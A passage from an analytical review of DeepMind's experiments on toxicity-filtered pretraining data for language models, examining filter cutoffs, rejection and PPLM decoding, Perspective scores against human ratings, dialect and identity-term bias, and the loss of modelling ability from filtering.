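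The later audits support this advice. The blocklist lets through disguised swearing and removes plain writing about sexuality or medicine. The audits give less support to the idea that replacing the list would make a corpus representative, because C4 without the blocklist is still only 0.11% AAE by a generous count, and some newer collections contain less AAE than C4.

Dodge and colleagues also predicted that models trained on such data would perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they trained no models to test this. Removing 42% of the documents in a dialect that supplies only one document in 900 might matter a great deal, because a language model has so few examples to learn from. The effect might be small, though, if the language model learns most of its AAE from quotations and dialogue in documents that the dialect model labels as WAE.

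## DeepMind's models trained on toxicity-filtered text

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained one model on all of C4 and three more on filtered versions of it. This let them measure how filtering affects a model, which an audit of the filter can't show. DeepMind's filtered models were never trained on the removed documents, unlike the GPT-2 that Gehman and colleagues retrained on non-toxic text.

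### How DeepMind filtered C4

The standard model has 1.4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For the other three models, Welbl and colleagues scored the C4 documents with Perspective, dropped every document that scored above a cutoff, and trained the same kind of model from scratch on the rest. They named each model after its cutoff. Train-filter@0.2 was trained without documents that scored above 0.2, so a lower number means a stricter filter.

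| Model | Documents kept | Share of C4 kept | Share of removed documents that scored below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 365 million | 100% | none removed |
| train-filter@0.2 | 311 million | 85% | about 96% |
| train-filter@0.1 | 209 million | 57% | about 99% |
| train-filter@0.05 | 78 million | 22% | about 99% |

They also reported that only 0.6% of C4 documents, about 2.2 million, scored 0.5 or more, and the last column follows from that figure. Even the mildest filter removed about 54 million documents, of which about 52 million scored below 0.5, meaning Perspective rated them more likely harmless than toxic.

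These cutoffs are very low. Welbl and colleagues put the advisable range for moderating content at 0.7 to 0.9, and they acknowledge that their filters exclude documents about which the classifier is uncertain. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) read Jigsaw's documentation as recommending cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose, and even DeepMind's mildest cutoff is below that range. Jigsaw had also focused its efforts to reduce bias on the higher scores, so they may do little for a filter set at 0.05.

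Most of the documents the filters removed were not toxic, even if Perspective's scores are accurate probabilities. On that assumption, a document that scores 0.2 has an 80% chance of not being toxic. The number of documents in each score range then implies that 10% to 21% of those removed by the strictest filter were toxic. The share is far lower if Hartmann and colleagues are right that Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a dataset in which half the examples were toxic. In a corpus where 1% of documents are toxic, the formula given earlier converts a score of 0.2 to a probability of about 0.25%.

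A cutoff in the usual range would hardly have changed the corpus, since even 0.5 would have removed only 0.6% of it. But because DeepMind used low cutoffs, it did not train a model on text from which only the likely toxic documents had been removed, and a developer would probably want to know how such a model performs.

The filter may also have missed toxic text further down a page. If Perspective's 501-character limit applied to DeepMind's requests, a page with a polite opening and an abusive comment section could have passed the strictest filter.

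### Rejecting and steering the output

Welbl and colleagues compared these filters with two methods that act while the model is writing and need no change to its training text.

The simpler method is rejection. The model writes a continuation and a separate classifier scores it. If the score is below 0.01, the system keeps the continuation. Otherwise the model writes another, up to four in all. If none scores below 0.01, the system returns the one with the lowest score. The classifier was a version of BERT, an earlier Google language model, further trained on CivilComments, a Jigsaw collection of online comments. Each comment's training label was the share of annotators who had called it toxic. Welbl and colleagues used BERT so that Perspective would not both filter and grade the output.

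The other method is PPLM, which was slow but effective in Gehman and colleagues' tests. Before each new token, it adjusts the language model's internal activations in 15 small steps. These steps lower the toxicity that a small classifier predicts from the activations, while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. To save computation, Welbl and colleagues tested PPLM on 10,000 prompts instead of 100,000.

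### Scores on RealToxicityPrompts

The table gives the probability of toxicity for continuations of 20 tokens.

| Model and method | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| train-filter@0.2 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| train-filter@0.1 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| train-filter@0.05 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Standard, rejection | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
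| train-filter@0.2, rejection | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| train-filter@0.1, rejection | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| train-filter@0.05, rejection | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Standard, PPLM | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Standard, PPLM and rejection | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| train-filter@0.05, PPLM | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| train-filter@0.05, PPLM and rejection | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

For toxic prompts, the strictest training filter roughly halved the probability that at least one of 25 continuations would score above 0.5 for toxicity, from 0.87 to 0.41. If all toxic prompts were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, the share of continuations scoring above 0.5 would have fallen proportionally more, from 7.8% to 2.1%. Expected maximum toxicity fell less steeply, from 0.72 to 0.47.

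Rejection worked better than any training filter and didn't require retraining the language model, although producing a text with it can take four times as much computation. Rejection alone lowered the figure for toxic prompts to 0.31, and combining it with the strictest training filter lowered it to 0.08.

Welbl and colleagues compare their best results with the previous record, GPT-2 with PPLM, and report a 6-fold reduction on toxic prompts and a 17-fold reduction on non-toxic ones. The 17-fold figure is imprecise because it divides 0.17 by a figure rounded to 0.01, so the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to 34. The comparison also favours the old record, since Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM.

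A stricter filter did not always produce a lower score. Without a prompt, the stricter train-filter@0.1 was slightly more toxic than train-filter@0.2 (0.11 against 0.09) and had a higher expected maximum toxicity (0.32 against 0.30). With only one model per cutoff, the difference could be due to chance in training. On toxic prompts, adding PPLM to the combination of the strictest filter and rejection left toxicity at 0.08.

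On non-toxic prompts, the filtered models' scores are low enough for the classifier's mistakes to matter. An error rate of about 0.7% per continuation would produce a score of 0.17.

### Longer continuations

Welbl and colleagues repeated the 20-token test with continuations of up to 100 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence at the end, to avoid cut-off words and missing context.

| Model | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
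|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| train-filter@0.2 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| train-filter@0.1 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| train-filter@0.05 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

"Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models" describes the results as similar overall, but the filters look considerably more effective in the longer test. On toxic prompts, the standard model's score barely changed from the short test, while train-filter@0.05's score fell from 0.41 to 0.24. One explanation is that cut-off words and missing context caused a larger share of the filtered model's high scores in the short test. Another is that a filtered model writing a longer text moves on to a harmless subject, which dilutes the offensive opening. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

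In the longer test without a prompt, train-filter@0.1 again scored worse than train-filter@0.2, at 0.08 compared with 0.03. This odd result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in sampling, though the training run could still have caused it.

On toxic prompts, adding PPLM to train-filter@0.05 slightly lowered the probability of toxicity in the short test but raised it from 0.24 to 0.35 in the longer test. The PPLM figures come from the smaller set of prompts, but a difference of 0.11 is too large for that alone to explain.

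### A baseline that was already filtered

Welbl and colleagues conclude that toxic training data directly affects how much toxic text a model writes. Their standard model is an odd baseline for testing this, because C4 had already passed through the word blocklist. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding Perspective filtering to that blocklist, and filtering unprocessed web text could have a larger effect.

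The blocklist may help explain why the standard model did better than GPT-2 when neither was given a prompt, scoring 0.16 against 0.33. GPT-2's training data had about seven times C4's share of documents scoring 0.5 or more. On toxic prompts, however, the two models were almost equal, at 0.87 and 0.88. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison is weak evidence about the blocklist.

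The same cutoff can also remove very different amounts of text from different corpora. When Longpre and colleagues applied Perspective to a version of C4 made without the blocklist, a cutoff of 0.5 removed 24% of the data, compared with DeepMind's 0.6%. The blocklist removed only 7.6% of documents, so it cannot explain the whole gap if both figures count documents. However, it removed 21% of tokens, so the two teams may have counted differently. They may also have divided or scored long documents differently.

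### Why the strictest filters kept helping

Train-filter@0.2 was trained only on documents that Perspective rated as at most 20% likely to be toxic. Yet tightening the cutoff to 0.05 lowered the figure for toxic prompts from 0.63 to 0.41. The additional documents this removed all scored between 0.05 and 0.2, so most of them were probably harmless.

Some documents that passed the filter may still have contained toxic passages. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* that a document's score can misrepresent the toxicity of its parts. A long page with one abusive paragraph might get a low score, and a model trained on it could still learn some abuse. Their team at the chipmaker NVIDIA avoided the problem by cutting its corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens before scoring them.

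The filters probably also changed the kind of writing in the corpus. In NVIDIA's data, 18% of samples from a collection of books and 11% from a collection of stories scored 0.5 or more, compared with under 1% for Wikipedia, computer code and abstracts of medical papers. If low scores follow the same pattern, the 0.05 filter left DeepMind's model with a larger share of reference text and a smaller share of fiction and argument. Such a model will write fewer insults partly because it writes less dialogue. That counts as a reduction in toxicity, but it also limits what the model can write about.

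The remaining possibility is that the filters improved the score by removing harmless text that Perspective misjudges. Gehman and colleagues' experiment had also left this possibility open.

### Perspective chose the data and graded the result

The choice of classifier makes this last possibility hard to dismiss. Welbl and colleagues mention that they could have filtered the training data with BERT, but they chose Perspective because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation. This is a sensible way to test how far filtering can lower the score, but a poor way to measure how far it lowers toxicity, because any mistake that Perspective makes consistently affects both the training data and the score.

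Human raters also judged the filtered models less toxic, so some of the improvement was real. The RealToxicityPrompts scores are not enough to determine how much.

The rejection results are a partial check. Perspective played no part in choosing those outputs, yet its scores fell sharply, so the two classifiers must agree about a good deal of toxic text. They do not agree about all of it. If they did, rejection would return a toxic continuation only when all four attempts were toxic. With a share $q$ of toxic continuations, the probability of toxicity would be

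$$1 - (1 - q^4)^{25}$$

For $q$ = 7.8% this is about 0.1%, far below the measured 31%. Part of the gap must come from prompts that lead to abusive text on nearly every attempt, which the formula does not account for. Disagreement between the classifiers probably also contributes.

Agreement between BERT and Perspective is less convincing because both learned from Jigsaw data. The small classifier inside PPLM did too, using a set of comments Jigsaw released for a public competition. If Jigsaw's annotators tended to mark a harmless phrase as toxic, all three classifiers could make the same mistake. The check also covered only rejection, not the training filters. Testing those would have required a second classifier to grade the filtered models on the full benchmark, and Welbl and colleagues report no such scores.

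Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, did grade filtered models with a second classifier. They trained small models on a billion tokens of web text after removing everything that scored above 0.25 on Detoxify, an open-source classifier also built from Jigsaw's data. For a one-billion-parameter model, the probability of toxicity fell by 40%, from 0.59 to 0.36, when measured with Detoxify. It fell by 27%, from 0.56 to 0.41, when measured with the second classifier, which was trained to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotyping.

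Filtering therefore also lowers toxicity as measured by a classifier that wasn't used for the filtering, but by less. Some of the difference may arise because Perspective was used both to select the training data and to score the models' output. It could also mean that the filter was better at removing open insults than stereotypes. Either way, DeepMind's filters may not have achieved the whole reduction that Perspective measured.

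### No model trained on a random subset

Each filtered model was trained on a corpus that is both less toxic and smaller than the standard model's. The usual way to separate the two effects is to train another model on a random sample of the standard corpus, equal in size to the filtered one. Welbl and colleagues report no such model. They did train a smaller model, with 417 million parameters, on all of C4, but they report only measures of its language ability, not toxicity scores.

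Every model was trained for 300,000 updates of 256 sequences each, or 76.8 million sequences, regardless of the size of its corpus. The smallest corpus, produced by the strictest filtering, has 78 million documents. If each sequence held about one document, few of them would have been repeated in training. With longer sequences, training would have gone through the corpus several times. Welbl and colleagues saw no signs of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text instead of learning general patterns.

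A smaller corpus is unlikely to explain most of the fall in toxicity. The share of toxic documents in a random 22% of C4 would still be 0.6%, and a model that imitates its training text should produce roughly as much abuse as one trained on all of C4. Weaker models also don't seem to be much less toxic. Among Coalson and colleagues' unfiltered models, the probability of toxicity was 0.56 at 160 million parameters and 0.59 at one billion.

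Filtering also reduced toxicity in experiments that kept the corpus at full size. Coalson and colleagues replaced the text they removed with clean text, so the 40% reduction did not come from having less data. Prabhumoye and colleagues removed the 4.14% of samples that scored 0.5 or more on Perspective and added the same number of non-toxic ones. Across four models, the probability of toxicity fell by an average of 17%. By the same measure, over all prompts together, DeepMind's train-filter@0.2 was about 33% below its standard model. The two teams used different models and corpora, but one would expect a smaller effect from a filter that removes so much less. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) mixed posts from the message board 4chan into C4, and the resulting models became steadily more toxic as the share of 4chan posts grew.

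The missing model matters more when measuring the harm from filtering. The strictest filter raised the model's loss, and training a model on a random subset of the same size would show how much of that increase came from having fewer documents. Longpre and colleagues also found that models trained on filtered text did worse at answering questions, and they note that having less training data may be the reason.

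Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, ran this kind of control on a very small scale. They trained models on about 100 million words, once without the toxic sentences and once without an equal number of non-toxic ones. Both models lost about the same amount of language ability, but removing the toxic sentences reduced the preference for stereotypes much more. This suggests that the models lost ability because they had less text, whereas the change in their behaviour depended on which text was removed. The evidence is only indirect for DeepMind's results, because these models fill in missing words and the experiment measured bias, not toxic writing. Trhlik and colleagues also removed only about 3% of their sentences, while DeepMind's strictest filter removed 78% of the documents, so the loss of ability from having less text could be much larger there.

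## Human raters compared with Perspective scores

Welbl and colleagues also asked people to judge the text their models generated. The raters confirmed that toxicity had fallen, and they judged most of what Perspective still flagged after strong filtering to be harmless. The second finding is what one would expect when a filter works and the classifier makes occasional mistakes, so it is not a reason to doubt the first.

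### How DeepMind ran the rating study

The 49 raters were contractors on Google's internal labelling platform, with about an hour of training. They read a prompt from RealToxicityPrompts and a model's continuation of up to 100 tokens, then marked the continuation as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or "not sure". At least three people rated each text, with 300 texts for each model and method. Welbl and colleagues discarded the "not sure" answers, counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and averaged the scores.

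Raters were instructed to judge only the continuation, but in the context of the prompt. After "Poor people don't deserve to live", the ending "in nice houses" counts as toxic and "in squalor" doesn't. Perspective ignores context, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, so it would give the words "in nice houses" alone a low score. Some disagreements between raters and Perspective therefore arise because the raters took the prompt into account and Perspective didn't.

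High scores are rare in a filtered model's output, and a random sample of 300 texts would contain hardly any. Welbl and colleagues generated 100 continuations per prompt and sorted them by Perspective's score for the prompt and continuation together. They took 35% of the sample from scores below 0.25, 35% from 0.25 to 0.5, and 15% from each of the two bands above that. They then weighted the ratings to undo the over-sampling. In effect, the average rating is

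$$\bar h = \sum_b w_b\, h_b$$

where $h_b$ is the average rating in band $b$ and $w_b$ is that band's share of the model's ordinary output.

The weighted average is fair but imprecise. The lowest band supplied about 105 of the 300 texts. If 95% of a model's ordinary output falls in that band, a single text that every rater calls toxic raises the model's average by 0.9 percentage points, so rates of 1% and 2% would be very hard to tell apart.

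A much larger study would have put more strain on the human raters. To protect them, Welbl and colleagues limited texts scoring above 0.5 to at most 30% of the sample. Even so, 30% of the raters said at some point that the task affected their well-being much more than similar work without abusive text, and another 32% said it affected them a bit more.

### How far the raters agreed

Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, compares two amounts of disagreement:

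$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same text. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from randomly reassigning the same ratings among the texts.

Alpha was 0.49 for the standard model's texts and 0.48 overall. If 20% of the ratings were "toxic", two randomly chosen ratings would differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and an alpha of 0.49 would mean that two raters of the same text differed about 16% of the time. Social scientists often want an alpha of at least 0.8 and distrust data below 0.667, but toxicity ratings seldom get that high. Wulczyn and colleagues got only 0.45 for ratings of personal attacks on Wikipedia.

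With agreement this low, the rating of any one text is doubtful. An average over hundreds of texts is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out, though it still includes any bias that all the raters share.

Part of the disagreement came from the instructions, which Welbl and colleagues describe as quite open-ended. Raters had no clear rule for neutral reporting on war or crime, satire, abuse quoted by someone who objects to it, rudeness about Nazis, or educational writing about sexual health. Of the seven people who rated a continuation of a news report about a fatal motorbike accident, three called it not toxic, two called it toxic and two weren't sure.

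### Toxicity also fell according to the raters

Average human ratings fell along with average Perspective scores across the models and methods, and the order was largely the same on both measures. In DeepMind's summary of the work, Welbl and colleagues write that reductions in human-judged toxicity "largely matched" the improvement in the automatic scores.

In a smaller test, the models continued tweets. Averaged over two sets of tweets, the raters' score fell from about 0.105 for the standard model to 0.03 for train-filter@0.05, a drop of roughly 70%. Perspective's scores in the same test imply a drop of about 80% in flagged continuations, assuming that all prompts in a set are equally likely to produce one. The two figures are close, but the standard errors on the raters' scores are large enough that the true reduction could be anywhere from about a quarter to almost complete.

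The raters found the filtered model's text almost as coherent as the standard model's, so the filtered model's better toxicity ratings did not come from writing nonsense. For comprehensibility, the standard model scored 0.98 and train-filter@0.05 scored 0.97. Consistency with the prompt was 0.92 and 0.90, and grammar was 0.98 for both.

### What Perspective still flagged

For continuations with Perspective scores above 0.75, however, the average human rating fell to near zero as the interventions got stronger, while the average Perspective score stayed at about 0.85. After strong filtering, most of these texts were false positives. The samples were small, with about 45 texts per model or method in this band, and only three when Welbl and colleagues combined the strictest training filter with rejection and PPLM.

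Their examples from the strictest training filter with rejection are odd. Perspective gave 0.90 to both a description of an India pale ale and a passage about salmon farming regions and shellfish, 0.87 to a comparison of truffle oils, and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons. It gave 0.81 to a review of a music app named "Idiot B+", probably because of the name. The letters inside "bass" and "bassoon" might have raised the advertisement's score, but nothing similar explains the score for the salmon passage.

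Other false positives fit the known pattern of high scores for harmless text that contains identity terms. An anniversary greeting to gay friends, written all in capitals, scored 0.89, and travel copy recommending a city for a gay and lesbian weekend scored 0.80.

The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's high-scoring continuations (those above 0.5), compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. For the filtered model, train-filter@0.05, it appeared in 30.2% of high-scoring continuations. The odds that a high-scoring continuation contained the word were about ten times higher for the filtered model, so the number without the word must have fallen by a factor about ten times larger than the number with it. The share could therefore rise even if the filtered model didn't write more about gay people. For "Muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%, and the odds roughly tripled.

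One of the DeepMind researchers read 50 of the flagged texts about gay people and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. With one reader and 50 texts, the true share of clear false positives could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 45%. If the 50 are typical of train-filter@0.05, false positives containing "gay" would make up only about a fifth of what Perspective flagged from that model, even if every unclear text were harmless. Identity terms are an important source of error, but the errors on the ale and salmon texts had other causes.

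The problem with identity terms persisted in 2026. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) compared Perspective's "identity attack" score with annotators' judgments of posts containing reclaimed slurs. Some of the largest gaps were on posts that repeated or combined slurs, where annotators could tell that the writer was quoting hateful content or using the words in a reclaimed sense.

### Why a working filter leaves mostly false positives

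Let $T$ be the share of a model's continuations that are toxic. Let $s$ be the share of toxic continuations that the classifier flags, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The flagged rate is then

$$p = sT + f(1-T)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation for language models that grade other models' answers. The classifier's precision, the share of flagged texts that are toxic, is $sT/p$.

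The table works through some invented cases with 10,000 continuations. At the start, 1,000 are toxic, $s$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.01.

| What changes | Toxic texts | Toxic and flagged | Harmless but flagged | All flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before filtering) | 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 890 | 90% |
| The model writes much less toxic text | 50 | 40 | about 100 | about 140 | 29% |
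| The model stops writing harmless text that the classifier misreads | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 800 | 100% |
| The model's toxic text becomes harder to detect | 1,000 | 40 | 90 | 130 | 31% |

When the model writes much less toxic text, precision falls from 90% to 29% even though the classifier is as good as before, because there are far fewer toxic texts to flag correctly and slightly more harmless ones to flag by mistake. The flagged rate falls by 84% while the true rate of toxic text falls by 95%, so the score understates the improvement.

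As suspected, DeepMind's filters probably lowered the score partly by removing harmless text that Perspective misreads, but this is a poor explanation for most of the fall. In the table, removing such text lowers the score by only 10%, because only a tenth of the flagged texts were mistakes to begin with. It also raises precision, whereas DeepMind's raters found that precision fell. For the standard model, raters were more likely to call a text toxic if it had a higher score.

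The suspicion is stronger when toxicity is already rare. If 50 of 10,000 texts are toxic and $f$ falls from 1% to 0.1%, the number of flagged texts drops from about 140 to 50. This would look like a 64% improvement, even though the model writes as much abuse as before. A comparison between two heavily filtered models could easily mislead in this way.

The last row of the table is more troublesome. A filter based on Perspective removes the abuse that Perspective detects, so a model trained on the remaining text might learn to be abusive in ways that Perspective misses. The flagged rate and the precision would then look almost the same as after a real improvement. The only way to tell the difference is to have people read texts with low scores. DeepMind did this, drawing 70% of its sample from texts scoring below 0.5, and the weighted average still fell, which rules out the worst version of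 the problem. A smaller shift towards abuse that Perspective doesn't detect remains possible. It would fit the result of Coalson and colleagues, who measured a smaller gain with a second classifier than with the one they used for filtering.

### Correcting the score

If someone knows $s$ and $f$, they can recover the true rate from the flagged rate:

$$T = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Lee and colleagues recommend estimating the two error rates from texts that people have also judged. They show that an uncorrected score is too high when the thing being counted is rare and too low when it is common. With the error rates in the table, the switch comes when about 4.8% of the texts are toxic.

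For a well-filtered model, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. With 140 flagged texts in 10,000 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives a true rate of about 0.5%. If the false-positive rate were really 1.2%, the estimate would fall by half, and at 1.4% it would be zero. Measuring a false-positive rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points would require human judgments of some 9,500 harmless texts, whereas DeepMind had 300 texts per model or method.

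The error rates must also be measured on the same kind of text as the score. Error rates from the standard model's output may not apply to a model trained on data filtered with Perspective, so each filtered model would need its own human-rated sample.

### Correlations between raters and classifiers

Welbl and colleagues also calculated Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the same texts. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The table shows how well Perspective and DeepMind's separate BERT classifier each matched the raters.

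| Model and method | Perspective and raters | BERT and raters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| train-filter@0.2 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| train-filter@0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| train-filter@0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Standard, rejection | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Standard, PPLM | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| train-filter@0.05, rejection | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| train-filter@0.05, PPLM and rejection | 0.49 | 0.60 |

With 300 texts, any of these figures could easily be off by 0.1 by chance. The drop from 0.49 for the standard model to 0.30 for train-filter@0.05 is probably real, but many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

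The correlation can fall even if the classifier gets no worse. In the invented example where toxic texts drop from 1,000 to 50, the correlation between being flagged and being toxic falls from 0.83 to 0.48, though $s$ and $f$ stay the same. DeepMind's over-sampling changes the numbers, but rarer toxicity should still lower the correlation.

Rarity should have affected BERT as well, though, and BERT's correlation fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. The smaller drop suggests that filtering with Perspective also made Perspective's own scores less reliable on the filtered model's text. The filter removed documents that Perspective scored highly, and when the resulting model still produces a high-scoring text, the score is more often wrong.

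The results for rejection fit this explanation less well. BERT chose those outputs, so its correlation with human ratings should have fallen most, but it rose slightly to 0.62 while Perspective's fell to 0.35. PPLM raised Perspective's correlation, which neither rarity nor selection explains. The safest conclusion seems to be that Perspective became a poorer guide to human judgment after training-data filtering, for reasons that are only partly clear.

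The correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores fell most among the highest scores. For toxic prompts, the correlation among texts scoring above 0.75 was 0.65 for the standard model and 0.13 for train-filter@0.05. In that range, Perspective scores were therefore almost no help in predicting which of the filtered model's texts people would rate as more toxic, although the 0.13 is based on few texts.

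### Other comparisons with human judgment

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, made a similar comparison without filtering any training data. Their method finds the words a model is more likely to write when told the text is toxic, and makes those words less likely. They applied it to the largest GPT-2 model, using 100 prompts from a part of RealToxicityPrompts that tends to produce very toxic text. Three crowd workers rated each continuation.

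Perspective flagged 69% of the ordinary model's continuations as toxic, and 31% after the change. The crowd workers judged 39% to be toxic before the change and 19.7% after it. The proportional reductions are almost the same (55% and 49%), so the improvement was real here too, although Perspective's reduction was about twice as large in percentage points.

Constant error rates cannot produce that result. By the formula for $p$, a fall in $T$ changes the flagged rate by $s-f$ times that amount, and $s-f$ is at most 1. Here the flagged rate fell by 38 points and the human rate by 19. Even if Perspective flagged every toxic text, it must also have flagged about 49% of the harmless continuations from the ordinary model and 14% from the changed one. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The likely reason is that harmless continuations of very toxic prompts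 often contain crude words, and the method removed many of those words along with the abuse. This is the "removal of misread text" from the table, and it happened alongside a real fall in toxicity.

Human raters found a more modest improvement from a later method. *Whispering Experts* (2024) reduced toxicity by turning down neurons that respond to toxic text. Annotators compared pairs of continuations from seven models, with and without the intervention. They found the changed model's text less toxic in 35% of pairs and the original's less toxic in 14%, and saw no difference in the rest. They also found the changed text less coherent in 32% of pairs, whereas DeepMind's raters saw no loss of coherence from training-data filtering.

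Perspective can match people closely on machine-written text. For *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024), three of the researchers labelled text that models had written about images. Their agreement was 0.88 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that allows for chance, and stayed at 0.88 when they added Perspective as a fourth annotator with a cutoff of 0.3. On a second set of texts, which they checked for bias towards social groups, adding Perspective lowered agreement from 0.86 to 0.72. Three colleagues are likely to agree with one another more than 49 contractors do, but the result also fits DeepMind's finding that Perspective's scores tracked human judgment fairly well before detoxification.

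### Continuations of African American English tweets

Welbl and colleagues also tested whether the models wrote more toxic text after prompts in African American English (AAE) than after prompts in White-aligned English (WAE). They used tweets from the collection by Blodgett and colleagues as prompts, keeping those with a probability above 0.8 of belonging to one of the two dialects. Perspective scored 25 continuations of each tweet, and raters judged 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect.

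| Model | Measure | AAE prompts | WAE prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Perspective, probability of toxicity | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Standard | Average human rating (standard error) | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| train-filter@0.05 | Perspective, probability of toxicity | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| train-filter@0.05 | Average human rating (standard error) | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

Perspective scored the standard model's output as clearly more toxic after AAE prompts, and a gap remained even with the strictest filter. The human raters saw hardly any difference between the dialects. Welbl and colleagues take this as a sign of the limits of automatic evaluation, and given what earlier studies found about Perspective and AAE, they may well be right.

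However, the test is too small to reliably detect a gap of the size that Perspective measured. Perspective's figures of 0.72 and 0.59 cover 25 continuations per prompt. If all prompts in a set were alike, they would correspond to about 5.0% and 3.5% of single continuations, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. The raters' averages are for single continuations, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Detecting the gap reliably would take several thousand rated continuations per dialect.

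Perspective's scores might also differ for reasons other than classifier error. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the WAE tweets. Some of that difference is probably bias, but if the AAE tweets also contained more swearing, a model that continued them in the same style would produce more swearing too. Raters were judging whether the continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt, so they could reasonably decide that this swearing did not.

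Similar toxicity also does not mean that the models served both dialects equally well. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested other detoxification methods, and crowd workers rated the continuations of AAE prompts lower in quality.

### Whose judgment the ratings reflect

DeepMind's instructions did not tell raters that a prompt might be in AAE, although Sap and colleagues had shown in 2019 that such a note makes people less likely to find a tweet offensive. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge the omission. They argue that a language model has no identity and so cannot safely use reclaimed slurs, even where a member of the group could, but they accept that this is wrong for some applications. If the omission had any effect, it probably made the AAE continuations seem more toxic to raters, which makes the small difference between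 the dialects somewhat more reassuring.

Ratings also vary with the raters' attitudes. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and a second group of 173 rate 571 posts. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts much less offensive, with a correlation of -0.51 in the larger group. The effects for AAE were weaker. In the second group, conservative raters and those with traditionalist views rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive. The researchers had expected White and Black raters to rate AAE posts differently, but found no measurable difference.

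Sap and colleagues also found that, for anti-Black posts, Perspective scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and they call this part of their work a pilot study. Still, when a Perspective score and a person's rating of a post differ, it isn't always obvious which is wrong.

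DeepMind mixed texts from all the models before sending them to the same pool of raters. An unusually strict or tolerant pool would have shifted every model's average in the same direction, so it is unlikely to explain the finding that filtering lowered toxicity. The comparison between dialects is more vulnerable to rater bias, because a rater's attitude towards AAE affects the ratings for only one of the dialects.

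## Losses in dialect, identity and general language modelling

The filters made DeepMind's models worse at predicting every kind of text that Welbl and colleagues tested, including harmless text. Predictions worsened most for toxic text, which was partly intended. Among harmless text, they worsened more for tweets in African American English (AAE) than for tweets in White-aligned English (WAE), and more for Wikipedia sentences about women than for those about men.

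### General language ability

Welbl and colleagues measured each model's loss on C4 documents held back from training, both overall and in three bands of Perspective score. They also measured it on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | Standard, 1.4 billion parameters | train-filter@0.2 | train-filter@0.1 | train-filter@0.05 | Standard, 417 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
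| All of C4 | 2.37 | 2.42 | 2.48 | 2.66 | 2.62 |
| C4, score below 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.33 | 2.32 | 2.47 | 2.55 |
| C4, score 0.1 to 0.5 | 2.43 | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.80 | 2.68 |
| C4, score 0.5 or more | 2.62 | 3.16 | 3.28 | 3.52 | 2.91 |
| Wikipedia | 2.87 | 2.93 | 2.97 | 3.14 | 3.19 |

(They also give 2.40 for the standard model's loss on C4, a difference too small to matter here.)

The strictest filter raised the overall loss by 0.29, increasing perplexity by about a third. This made the model's overall loss slightly worse than that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, 70% fewer than the filtered one. But the filtered model did better than the smaller one on Wikipedia and the least toxic C4 documents, and worse on everything with a toxicity score above 0.1.

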